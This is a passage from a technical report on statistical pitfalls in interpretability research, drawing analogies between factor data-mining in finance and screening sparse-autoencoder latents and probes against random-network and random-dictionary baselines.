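The practical disagreement is over factors with t-statistics between about 2 and 3. In Chen's simulation of Harvey and colleagues' model, about 95 factors fall between the thresholds of 2.27 and 2.95, and 11 of them are worthless. That would satisfy an investor who spreads money across all 95, but it might not satisfy an economist who wants to build a theory on one of them. Jensen and colleagues take the investor's view and argue that, in finance, missing a real factor is about as harmful as accepting a worthless one. Harvey and colleagues put more weight on keeping worthless factors out of the journals.

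The number of unpublished failures is also unresolved, and a better formula cannot recover it from the published record. Harvey and colleagues' main estimate assumes that half of the results with t-statistics between 1.96 and 2.57 are missing. When they assumed two-thirds instead, the estimated number of attempts almost doubled, from 1,378 to 2,696, and the worthless share of those attempts rose from 44% to 72%. Their model then implies that about 22% of factors with t-statistics above 2 are worthless, up from 9%.

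None of these papers discusses neural networks, but this last problem should be easier to solve there. A researcher who searches an SAE dictionary for a concept can record the score of every latent, including the failures, and calculate the share that pass. Interpretability researchers usually don't know how often a meaningless latent would pass by luck, which is the 5% in Chen's formula.

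## Screening thousands of autoencoder latents for one concept

The most common search in interpretability starts with labelled texts, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. A researcher runs the texts through a network, records how strongly each SAE latent activates on each one, and ranks the latents by how closely they track the label. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) lists the usual ranking scores as correlations, differences in average activation between the two classes, and a separate significance test for each latent. The researcher then reports the top-ranked latents as, say, "sentiment features".

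Suppose the dictionary has 32,768 latents and none is related to the label. About 1,638 would still pass a 5% test, and about 88 would pass the t-statistic threshold of 3.0 that Harvey and colleagues recommended for factors. Bonferroni's rule requires a p-value of at most 0.05/32,768, or about 0.0000015, which corresponds to a t-statistic of about 4.8. That is higher than the average of 4.2 among the published factors in Harvey and colleagues' collection. With thousands of texts, the t-statistic follows a normal distribution and is usually called z.

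### Significance when data are cheap

If a latent has a small correlation $r$ with the label across $n$ independent texts, then

$$z \approx r\sqrt{n}.$$

A latent can therefore reach 4.8 through a strong correlation or a large number of texts. The table gives the weakest correlation that passes and what that correlation means for a latent that fires on 10% of texts when half the texts are positive.

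| Texts | Weakest correlation that passes | Fires on positive texts | Fires on negative texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.075 | 12.3% | 7.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.015 | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 10.14% | 9.86% |

In finance, a threshold of 4.8 would exclude nearly all weak factors. A factor with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4 would need about 144 years of returns to reach it, and the American data cover 100 years. But a latent with a correlation of 0.02 needs only about 58,000 texts, which take little computing time to process.

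Small correlations with sentiment are easy to find. Positive and negative reviews differ in length, in vocabulary and in the films they discuss, so a latent that fires on commas or on horror films will have some correlation with sentiment. The null hypothesis of exactly zero correlation is therefore false for almost every latent, and with enough texts almost every latent will pass a significance test. Corrections for multiple testing are designed to remove correlations that arise by chance, so they will not remove these real ones.

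*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) is an extreme case, though it tested neurons instead of latents. It compared 156 passages of Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with 153 passages that GPT-4 wrote in imitation, and tested 32,768 neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 Medium. At the 5% level, 27,122 of them (83%) responded differently to the two sets. These are unlikely all to be neurons for literary style, since a Victorian story and a modern imitation differ in many other ways. When Enkhbayar switched off 50 highly discriminating neurons while the model was writing, its score for literary style rose from 0.793 to 0.997 instead of falling. These figures are rough, because the passages overlap and so are not independent, and the paper gives the largest standardised difference as 1.4 in one place and 3.12 in another.

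One remedy is to test against a minimum effect instead of zero. If the null is that the correlation is no larger than 0.1, the observed correlation must be about 0.17 to pass with 4,096 texts and about 0.105 with a million. Extra texts make the estimate more precise without letting in latents weaker than the minimum. The researcher still has to justify the minimum, and correlation is not always the right scale. A latent that fires on 1% of texts, all of them positive reviews, has a correlation of only about 0.10 with a balanced label, because it is a very reliable sign of a positive review but misses 98% of positive reviews.

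*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests a different kind of minimum effect. The study trained SAEs on two small language models and matched each latent with the next token that was most over-represented when it fired. A latent passed if that token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 candidates built to be meaningless, such as random directions and scrambled latents, failed. The study then took the 150 latents with the greatest over-representation from each of four model layers, removed each one's contribution, and checked on fresh text whether the model got worse at predicting its token in particular. This happened for 45% of the latents it could evaluate, compared with 0.5% of control latents with similar activity. A high minimum therefore picks out better candidates, but more than half of the strongest ones had no detectable effect specific to their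 token, though some may have had effects too weak for the ablation test to detect.

### When texts are scarce

Corrections for multiple testing matter more when nobody can produce more data. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) uses SAE latents to study how an experiment changes what people write. The claims are about the people rather than the network, and each respondent supplies only one text. Carlson gives an example with 10,000 latents, of which the experiment truly affects 100. Even if a 5% test finds all 100, it also flags about 495 of the other 9,900, so 83% of the discoveries are false.

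Carlson reanalysed several published experiments with two rules. One limits the chance of any false discovery to 5%, and the other limits the chance of five or more false discoveries to 5%. Both estimate the correlations between latents from the data instead of assuming the worst case.

| What respondents did | Texts | Latents tested | Discoveries under the "any" rule | Discoveries under the "five or more" rule |
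|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained inflation after reading an expert's account | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Explained inflation after reading a news article | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Explained why someone opposed defunding the police | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |

In the first experiment, 97 latents passed a plain Bonferroni correction. With 758 texts, a latent needs a correlation of about 0.16 with the treatment to pass, which is at least a moderate association. The results also agreed with earlier work. The expert's account gave pent-up demand as the cause, and one of the latents that became more common fires on words such as "consumer", "demand" and "spending". It rose by nearly as much as the original researchers' hand-coded measure.

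But the stricter rule was no better at selecting meaningful latents. In the news experiment, one of the three latents it selected fires on "a" or "an" before "result", and none of the three had a label that met Carlson's standard of accuracy. Only the looser rule selected latents about supply and demand.

### How knockoffs work

All these tests evaluate one latent at a time, although latents are often correlated. Model-X knockoffs test them together and control the FDR by comparing each latent with an artificial copy of itself.

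1. The researcher draws a copy of every latent without looking at the labels. The copies must be such that exchanging any set of latents with their copies would leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. Each copy then has the same correlations with the other latents as its original.
2. The researcher fits one model that predicts the label from the originals and the copies together.
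3. Each latent receives a score, $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is the model's coefficient for the original and $\tilde\beta_j$ its coefficient for the copy.
4. The researcher accepts every latent whose score is at least $\tau$, the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le q,$$

where $q$ is the chosen FDR and # means "the number of".

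If a latent adds nothing to the prediction once the other latents are known, it is interchangeable with its copy, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless latents score above $t$. The extra 1 in the formula makes the rule slightly stricter.

The guarantee holds no matter how the label depends on the latents, but the researcher must know the distribution of the latents, as *SelectPFN* (2026) explains in its review of the method. The copies must also differ enough from the originals. Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès, who introduced knockoffs in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), point out that the method cannot find anything unless the model tends to choose real variables before their copies.

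### Enkhbayar's 129 latents

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to latents from an SAE with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Estimating the correlations between latents requires more texts than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. A logistic regression on these latents and their knockoff copies, with a target FDR of 10%, selected 129 latents at a threshold of 0.158.

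With 129 latents at or above the threshold, the rule permits at most 11 at or below −0.158, because (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and (1 + 12)/129 is just over 0.1. These include the latents with the five most negative scores, from −0.297 to −0.445. Under this method, useless latents should score below zero about half the time, and their negative scores are used to estimate the method's errors. Enkhbayar, however, describes the latents with strongly negative scores as actively misleading.

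The 10% figure depends on the copies being valid, which is the weakest part of the study. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) with the same means and correlations as the latents. *Model-free Feature Screening and FDR Control with Knockoff Features* (2019) notes that matching means and covariances gives exact copies only when the variables are jointly Gaussian. SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, while Gaussian copies take negative values and are practically never zero. One of the ten highest-scoring latents fires on only 5% of the sentences. Enkhbayar nevertheless states in the introduction that the method does not assume normality.

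Earlier simulations suggest that the error can be large. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) used data from a mixture of Gaussian distributions. Copies drawn from a suitable mixture gave an FDR of 18%, while copies drawn from a single Gaussian gave 56%. The extra mistakes were useless variables that seemed important because they correlated with useful ones. The faulty copies did not share enough of that correlation to seem equally important. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) tested sparse variables, which are closer to SAE latents. Copies that matched only means and covariances again failed to control the FDR, but copies from a trained neural network controlled it.

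The true FDR among the 129 latents could therefore be well above 10%. Enkhbayar could measure it by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from a known subset of latents, and counting how many others the method selects.

The copies are also random, so a new draw changes the scores and possibly the list. Enkhbayar used a single random seed for everything. *SelectPFN* mentions an existing remedy, derandomisation, which reduces the variability from a single draw.

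Two other figures in the paper provide little support. The regression classified 77.4% of the sentences correctly, but it was trained on those same sentences. With 1,024 predictors, an unpenalised linear classifier would fit about 72% of 4,096 random labels. Enkhbayar's regression had a penalty, which reduces this overfitting. A caption attributes the 77.4% to a model with only the 129 selected latents, for which the random-label figure would be about 57%. Measuring accuracy on new sentences would have avoided the problem, and the dataset has tens of thousands more.

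Enkhbayar also reports that the selected latents score far above the rest, with a standardised difference of 1.79. But those scores determined which latents were selected, and taking the top 129 of 512 random draws from a bell curve would give a difference of about 2.7.

Enkhbayar concludes that 75% of the latents "represent noise or spurious correlations". This counts latents that failed a test as false, the same mistake Chen found in Harvey and colleagues' paper on factors. The scores suggest a slightly lower limit, because only 180 of the 512 are zero or negative. If useless latents are as likely to score above zero as below, at most about 360 latents, or 70%, should be useless.

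Knockoffs test whether a latent adds information beyond the others, so a latent that fails may still track sentiment well. Two latents that duplicate each other can both fail. Such overlap is common in a related setting. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined neurons said to detect false answers and found that 19 of the 22 selected had correlations stronger than 0.7 with others. A latent with no connection to sentiment may also represent something else well. Because Enkhbayar chose the 512 latents for their activity, the 25% pass rate is weak evidence about the remaining 32,256.

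### Other ways to control errors

Guo and colleagues selected latents with the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, which is much simpler to apply than knockoffs. Dobriban (2026) proved in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* that the rule's false discovery rate can exceed its set limit when tests are correlated and count large positive and negative results alike, which is how researchers usually screen latents. The proof uses specially constructed correlations, so it does not imply that the rule fails badly on real dictionaries.

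Another problem arises because more text is easy to collect. A researcher who keeps adding texts until a latent becomes significant will accept a useless latent far more than 5% of the time. E-values avoid this. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses them to check behaviours that automated searches report in language models. It compares an e-value to the money held by a gambler who started with one dollar and bet against the null. If the null is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however often the gambler looks at the results.

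Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, used ablations to calculate e-values for 89 latents in GPT-2 small on the task described earlier, in which the model must continue a sentence with "Mary" and not "John". Khera combined the e-values with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg rule that is valid under any dependence, and accepted six latents at an FDR of 5%. For that, each of the six needed an e-value of at least 297, equivalent to a bet that turned $1 into $297. Five of them already had published interpretations that fit the task. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, develops similar guarantees for patching and ablation experiments more generally.

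Gaussian knockoffs selected none of Khera's 89 latents. This is weaker evidence against knockoffs than it seems, because at a 5% FDR the rule described above must select at least 20 latents or none. Even with no negative scores beyond the threshold, the ratio is 1 divided by the number selected, which is above 5% for fewer than 20. If only a handful of latents matter for a task, the rule will usually select none.

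### The null sets the limit

Chen's upper limit on the false discovery rate (FDR) applies to latents as well as to factors. The limit is the share of tests that would pass under the null divided by the share that actually pass. In an SAE screen, the researcher can count the latents that pass, but it is difficult to know how many would pass under the null.

In a hypothetical screen, 8,192 of 32,768 latents (25%) pass a 5% test. If 5% would pass under the null, the FDR is at most 5/25, or 20%. Suppose the researcher then builds a better null, which keeps the differences in length and vocabulary between the two sets of texts but removes the concept, and 20% of latents pass under it. The limit rises to 20/25, or 80%, although no score has changed. A "false" discovery used to mean a latent that did not track the label at all, but now it means one that tracks the label no better than it would without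 the concept. Because 80% is an upper limit, the actual share of false discoveries could be that high or lower.

The literary neurons show the same weakness. Since 83% of them passed, the upper limit on the false discovery rate under the usual null is about 6%, yet we learn almost nothing about style from the result. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar doubt about latents that researchers select by comparing text with and without reasoning. Its analysis suggests that sparse training can favour simple, stable cues that accompany reasoning over the more varied reasoning process itself. Testing against a null of zero correlation cannot distinguish latents that track these cues from latents that track the process.

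*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) looks for neurons devoted to single concepts in models of tabular data. Its null hypothesis is that no neuron is preferentially associated with any concept. A neuron must therefore stand out from the others, so a weak association that they all share is not enough.

A suitable null can also strengthen a finding. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, 45% of the enriched latents passed the ablation test, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. By Chen's formula, at most about 1% of the latents that passed would be false by that standard. The estimate is imprecise because 0.5% is about two of the 405 control latents.

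## Comparing a finding with random networks and random dictionaries

The words of a film review reveal much of its sentiment, and almost any way of turning words into numbers preserves some of that information. If a probe predicts sentiment with 70% accuracy, where chance is 50%, its success may therefore come from the texts rather than from anything the network learned. To find out, a researcher needs a null that keeps the texts and removes what the network learned. Economists met a similar problem when they found that random numbers could pass a standard test of what drives stock returns.

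### Useless factors

Economists test economy-wide variables, such as consumption growth, as well as characteristics of companies. In theory, investors demand a higher average return for holding stocks that are more sensitive to the variable. The usual test has two steps.

1. For each portfolio of stocks, the researcher regresses monthly returns on the variable. The slope, $\beta$, is the portfolio's sensitivity.
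2. For each month, the researcher regresses the returns of all the portfolios on their betas. The slope, $\gamma$, is the extra return per unit of sensitivity in that month. The researcher averages $\gamma$ over all the months and calculates a t-statistic against the null that its true value is zero.

Kan and Zhang (1997), in *Two-Pass Tests of Asset Pricing Models with Useless Factors*, tested random numbers, which have no connection with any stock, on 100 portfolios of American stocks from 1963 to 1990. At the 5% level, the random numbers passed 14% of the time. When Kan and Zhang added each portfolio's sensitivity to the stock market as a control, the rate rose to 41%.

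The explanation lies in the structure of the returns. In any finite sample, a random series will have some accidental correlation with the market. Stocks tend to rise and fall together, so this one accident gives every portfolio an estimated beta roughly in proportion to its sensitivity to the market. In the extreme case where a single common factor $f$ causes all the movement in returns, the estimated betas on the random series are exactly

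$$b_i = c\,\beta_i,$$

where $\beta_i$ is portfolio $i$'s true sensitivity to $f$ and $c$ is the accidental slope that links $f$ to the random series. The size of $c$ is luck, but the pattern across portfolios is real. If average returns follow the true betas, they also follow the useless ones.

The null hypothesis adds to the problem. In this test, $\gamma = 0$ means that every portfolio has the same expected return. That is false whichever variable the researcher is testing, so the test will often reject it in favour of whatever alternative the researcher proposes. Kan and Zhang call equal returns "not a very interesting benchmark".

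More data makes this problem worse. As the number of months $T$ grows, the useless betas shrink towards zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, but the differences in average returns do not shrink. The slope relating average returns to betas therefore grows with $\sqrt{T}$, and so does its t-statistic. With 1,200 months of simulated returns on ten portfolios, a useless factor passed a 10% test as much as 89% of the time.

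Kan and Zhang suggest first checking whether the betas differ from zero. They also suggest splitting the sample in half and requiring a significant result with the same sign in both halves. This requirement cut the false passes by more than half on average and reduced power only slightly. Researchers later found the problem in other methods too. *Too good to be true?* (Gospodinov, Kan and Robotti, 2019) reports that a model estimated by maximum likelihood appears to fit perfectly when it includes a factor unrelated to returns.

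Jonathan Lewellen, Stefan Nagel and Jay Shanken made a related criticism in 2010. Many studies tested their models on the same 25 portfolios, sorted by company size and book-to-market ratio. Returns on these portfolios depend almost entirely on three known factors, so any new variable somewhat correlated with those factors can seem to explain average returns very well. A high score on these portfolios is weak evidence for a model because so many variables would achieve one.

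None of this work concerns neural networks, and the analogy to them comes from this report. Text, like stock returns, has strong structure of its own, which a null hypothesis of pure chance does not account for.

### The test against random networks

The best-known warning in interpretability research comes from brain imaging. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They deliberately did not correct for multiple testing, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) uses "dead salmon" for a similar result in AI, where a researcher runs a full analysis on a network known to contain no relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation.

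Their simplest example uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with all its weights randomised. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, correlated its activations with sentiment, and found several correlations that were significant at the 5% level. A correction for multiple testing would remove most of these, as it did for the salmon. The correction would not help when a probe performs far better than chance on the random network, because the probe has found a real pattern in the text.

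For such cases, Méloux and colleagues propose a test that works with almost any interpretability method.

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score, $T_{\text{obs}}$. This could be the accuracy of a probe or the share of behaviour that a circuit preserves.
2. Create $B$ networks with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Apply the whole method to each one, including any training or searching, and record the scores.
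4. Calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least } T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}.$$

If three of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the $p$-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. The 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network's score would be equally likely to take any rank among the 101 scores, so the $p$-value would be 5% or below at most 5% of the time.

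This holds for any $B$, but $p$ can never be smaller than $1/(B+1)$. Twenty random networks are enough for a single test at the 5% level, since 1/21 is about 0.048. Correcting for multiple testing quickly increases the number needed. Bonferroni's rule requires at least 239 random networks for 12 layers and 655,359 for 32,768 latents.

Researchers can avoid most of this burden by defining the score as the best result of the whole search. They would compare the highest-scoring latent in the trained network with the highest-scoring latent in each random network. Each random network then has as many chances to produce a fluke as the trained one had.

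### Sentiment, grammar and geography

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. They scored every probe on data not used in its training.

The sentiment test trained a probe at every layer of BERT on activations averaged over each of 1,000 film-review sentences. The probes on all the trained layers did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. Probes can work on a random network because every "awful" starts out as the same vector, and random layers scramble that vector without completely erasing it. The average over a sentence therefore retains some information about its words, and a probe can learn which words tend to appear in bad reviews.

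BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Each probe had 768 inputs and about 900 training sentences, so its accuracy was probably imprecise, and the test could have missed a real advantage. The trained network's advantage also grew towards the later layers. Concluding from a failed test that no difference exists would repeat the mistake that Chen found in the debate about factors.

The second task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in 500 sentences. The middle layers of BERT beat the random networks, though by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. The other layers did not beat the random networks, but again, they may still contain the information. Many words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so knowing the word is often enough to identify it. Méloux and colleagues argue that the relevant quantity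 is how much the trained network adds to what the input already provides.

For geography, they trained probes on the language model Pythia-160M to predict latitude and longitude from place names. The score was $R^2$, the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe predicts. A probe that always guesses the average location scores zero. This time they randomised only the layers and kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer.

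The raw embeddings gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers reduced it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random networks' scores. Such a small difference can be highly statistically significant when the random networks score almost the same as one another.

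The choice of what to randomise also affects the interpretation. The embeddings are trained too, so an $R^2$ of 0.45 shows that the model had learned something about where places are. Keeping the embeddings in the null makes that knowledge part of the baseline, so the result measures what the layers add. Testing whether the model knows any geography requires randomising the embeddings as well.

### Choosing what to randomise

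Méloux and colleagues list several other nulls and recommend reporting which one a study used. The table lists the question each null suits.

| Null | What remains | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | The texts and the architecture | Did training make any difference? |
| Randomise the layers but keep the trained embeddings | Learned word vectors | Do the layers add anything to the word vectors? |
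| Randomise one block of the network | Everything learned elsewhere | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Rotate the activations at random | Distances and angles between activations | Is the result special to these particular neurons? |
| Shuffle the labels | The activations, with no link to the concept | Is there any association with the label at all? |
| Use an early training checkpoint | Whatever the network learned early | Did the result emerge later in training? |

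Whether a null is useful depends on the claim. If $R$ is a rotation, then $(Rw)\cdot(Rx) = w\cdot x$, so every linear probe on the original activations has a counterpart on the rotated activations that gives identical answers. Comparing a linear probe with rotated activations is therefore pointless. But a random rotation is a good null for the claim that one neuron detects a concept, because it replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all of them. If the mixtures detect the concept as well as the neuron does, the neuron has no special connection to that concept.

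Shuffled labels are common because they are easy to use, but they only rule out chance. They test the null of zero correlation from the previous section, so a probe that relies on differences in length or vocabulary will easily beat them.

Comparison with a random network helps show what training contributed. Researchers can also check the probe itself by keeping the network intact and changing the task. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, which give each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Cat" might always be category 7 and "run" always category 3. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the label for each word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that does well on both may be powerful enough to learn almost anything from the activations,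 so its success on the real task is weak evidence of how the network organises language.

### Labels for latents in random networks

Researchers train SAEs without choosing a concept in advance. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they used the trained network and three randomised versions: one with its weights from before training, one with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one that also had these new random weights but kept the trained embeddings.

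They also built a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, so that no token had the same vector twice.

For each SAE they sampled 100 latents, had a language model label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In fuzzing, a model is given the label and passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the latent fired on the marked tokens. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance.

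The control shows that the labelling procedure does not give high scores to everything. Latents received good labels when the network represented each word consistently, whether or not its layers had been trained.

Heap and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Suppose that an activation $x$ is a mixture of a few active features, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ records which features are active, the columns of $D$ are their directions, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

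$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are still active. A random layer also contains non-linear steps, and in simulations these sometimes made the output look sparser than the input. Heap and colleagues do not claim to know how much each effect contributes in a full network.

The latents themselves were not alike. For each one, Heap and colleagues measured how widely its activity was spread across different tokens, using the entropy

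$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token $i$. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Their latents were mostly detectors of one or a few tokens, which are easy to label accurately. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* made the same observation about the random-network examples in the appendix, all three of which were single-token latents.

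Other comparisons have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that label scores separated a trained one-layer network from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap in their smallest models. Another team found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, does not correspond to any single token, so a random network can pick up less of that structure from its input.

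### Dictionaries with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the dictionary normally. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept a trained network and prevented parts of the dictionary from learning. They also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew.

For the artificial data, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added together about 20 at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. They compared each true direction with the most similar latent, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions. They also measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

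When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered features were nearly all common ones. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reproduce much of the data while missing nearly all the rare ones.

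Even when all the features were equally common, the same three designs recovered almost none of them, though they explained about 67% of the variance. With 32 times as many latents as dimensions, many combinations of wrong directions can closely approximate an activation. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in this setting, but on a real network, partly random TopK dictionaries again performed nearly as well as fully trained ones.

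Korznikov and colleagues tested dictionaries of 73,728 latents on a real network, the language model Gemma-2-2B. The frozen-decoder baseline fixed the latents' directions at random values. The frozen-encoder baseline fixed the weights that determine when each latent fires, apart from its threshold. The "soft-frozen" baseline let each direction move but kept its cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The table gives their results for one SAE design at layer 12, averaged over three runs.

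| Dictionary | Explained variance | Accuracy of the best single latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The accuracy column shows how well a single latent, selected from the whole dictionary, identifies a concept such as sentiment or a person's profession. The causal editing score measures how well changing latents can make the model output, for example, that Paris is in Japan, without altering its other answers about Paris. Labels for soft-frozen latents scored about 0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

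Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but their results support a weaker claim. Their abstract reports baseline scores of 0.69 for accuracy and 0.73 for editing, compared with 0.72 on both for the trained SAEs. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and neither baseline achieved both scores. Selecting the best of several baselines separately for each measure is a mild form of data mining, here biased against the SAEs.

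The trained dictionaries also did better in their significance tests, which covered two SAE designs and a total of three layers from two networks. The trained version was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 of accuracy and 20 of 30 of editing. The remaining comparisons had little power to detect a difference because there were only three runs per dictionary.

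The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with an unrelated direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Training can therefore align soft-frozen latents with real features far more closely than chance would, though not perfectly. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68. These small drops suggest that the measures tolerate imprecise directions, but not that random directions would do equally well.

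The fully frozen decoder is better evidence that the measure is weak. Its directions are random, yet its best latent was nearly as accurate as the trained SAE's best latent. Some of this accuracy comes from searching over many latents. The best of 73,728 random directions will have a cosine of about 0.09 with any chosen direction, more than four times the typical value. The encoder could also still learn when each latent should fire, so only the decoder was random.

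The causal editing score has a different weakness. It averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, with about 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second. At the layer of Llama-3-8B that Korznikov and colleagues tested, one frozen dictionary that explained none of the variance scored 0.49, while the fully trained SAE scored only 0.53. This near tie mainly shows that neither dictionary was much use for editing.

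*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits a widely used set of SAE benchmarks by comparing scores across repeated runs, on artificial data with known features, and at different stages of training. Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using two of the set's measures.

### What a tie with a random baseline means

Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both deny that these experiments show SAE features are imaginary. A latent that fires on "Paris" in a random network has detected something real, because the word is in the text. If latents from trained and random networks score equally well, the score cannot show that training produced the trained network's latents. Some of those latents may still represent things that no random network could.

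An average score can hide differences between a trained network and a random one. Suppose that 90 of 100 sampled latents in a trained network detect single words and the other ten detect abstract ideas such as sarcasm. If all the labels are accurate, the average score will be the same as for a random network with 100 word detectors.

Finance researchers report a new factor's alpha, the return that known factors don't explain. Researchers could do the same for a latent by predicting its activity, or the concept it supposedly represents, from the words alone, and crediting the network only with what the words don't explain. A sarcasm latent would have a large alpha if it distinguished sincere from sarcastic uses of the same words, while a detector of the word "Paris" would have none.

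Whether the comparison matters depends on the claim. Someone who wants to flag messages about medicine may not care whether the network learned the concept or the feature just responds to medical words, as long as the flag works. But it would still be useful to know if a random network did equally well, because that suggests a simple word-based filter might work without the network.

Beating random networks is also, as Méloux and colleagues put it, "a low bar". It doesn't establish which of several incompatible explanations is right, for instance when a network has two pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. Every trained network also differs from a random one in many ways, so the null hypothesis of random weights is as surely false as Kan and Zhang's null hypothesis of equal returns. A researcher can therefore reject it for reasons unrelated to the concept a feature is labelled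 with.

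## Whether a plausible explanation counts as evidence

Economists usually guard against data mining by asking why a factor should work. The answer is usually either risk or mispricing. In a risk explanation, the stocks a factor favours do badly when investors can least afford losses, so investors demand a higher return for owning them. In a mispricing explanation, investors make a predictable mistake. If either explanation is convincing, the factor seems less likely to be a coincidence. Interpretability researchers rely on plausibility in a similar way when they accept a latent's label because it fits the texts on which the latent fires.

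### Putting a theory into the odds

A p-value takes no account of plausibility. In his 2017 presidential address to the American Finance Association, Campbell Harvey proposed a simple way to include it. The researcher first states the odds that the factor is false, before looking at the data, and then updates them with Bayes' rule:

$$\text{odds after the data} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{Bayes factor}.$$

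The Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the factor is false, divided by their probability if it is real. Harvey used its smallest possible value, the minimum Bayes factor, which is

$$e^{-t^2/2}.$$

The formula comes from the bell curve. If a factor's expected t-statistic is $m$, the probability of observing a value near $t$ is proportional to $e^{-(t-m)^2/2}$. A false factor has $m = 0$, which gives $e^{-t^2/2}$. The real factor that fits the data best has $m = t$, which gives 1.

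Suppose the odds are 20 to 1 against a factor being real. A t-statistic of 2 gives a minimum Bayes factor of 0.135, which cuts the odds to 2.7 to 1 and leaves a 73% chance that the factor is false. With a t-statistic of 3, the chance is 18%.

These percentages are lower limits because the calculation uses whichever alternative best fits the observed data. Any other alternative would give a higher percentage. For instance, if real factors of this kind had an expected t-statistic of 3, observing a 2 would leave an 82% chance that the factor was false, not 73%.

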